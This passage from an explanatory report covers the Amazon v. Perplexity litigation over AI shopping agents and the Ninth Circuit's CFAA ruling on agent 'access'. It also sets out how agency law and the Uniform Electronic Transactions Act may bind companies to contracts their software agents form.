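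Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a 2016 precedent favourable to Amazon, in which the Ninth Circuit appeals court let a platform revoke a third party's access even though users had shared their passwords with that third party. In March 2026 a district judge found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", and barred the Assistant from those accounts.

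The Ninth Circuit lifted that ban on 4 August. *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, in The Indian Express, calls the decision the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users may access online platforms. The court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026) depends on how the Assistant works. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. "Access" in this law means entering a computer system, and the court held that the user does this, with the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

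The court didn't decide whether a customer's consent overrides a website's refusal, because it found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers at all. Smith adds that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service, and leaves open tort claims and cases with different facts. Cooley warns in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) that agents that don't go through the user's own computer are legally riskier.

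On 10 September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then relied more on contract law, filing an amended complaint against Perplexity and blocking Muse, Meta's assistant. Shoppers who sent Muse to the site got a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". On this argument, shoppers can't authorise an agent if they have already promised Amazon not to.

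In the latest ruling, a federal judge cut parts of Amazon's amended complaint but let its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, as Eslinger (2026) reported on 1 December in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. No court has yet made a final decision on the merits.

Both sides have a reasonable point. A website can't apply its rules to agents it can't recognise, and agent makers often don't promise to respect such rules. Kadaboina cites a survey of 30 agents in which only six makers stated that their crawlers obey robots.txt, the file a site uses to ask automated visitors to keep out. But Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, and a company that can veto every rival's agent may use that power to protect its business. The accounts office should read the bank's terms before connecting an agent, because the clerk can't consent for the bank.

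### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, has long dealt with similar questions. Someone has actual authority if the words or conduct of the principal, the person they act for, lead them to reasonably believe they may act. They have apparent authority if the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe they may act, even if the principal has privately forbidden it. A purchasing manager whose employer has secretly lowered their spending limit may therefore still bind the employer to an order above the new limit.

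Apparent authority has to come from something the principal did. Whoever wrote the March email can't gain the right to speak for Norland just by signing as Norland. If Norland had introduced that person to its customers as its head of billing, the manufacturer would have a much better argument for relying on the new account number.

Software isn't an agent in this legal sense because it isn't a legal person and can't agree to act for someone or owe them duties. Courts may borrow from agency law by analogy, but they usually treat a program as something its user or owner operates. Kadaboina notes that contracts formed by "electronic agents" can still bind the people they act for, even without those people's awareness, under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that most US states have adopted. If the invoice agent accepts Norland's new price list in an email, a company subject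 to that law may have to pay those prices, even though its rules never gave the agent permission to negotiate.
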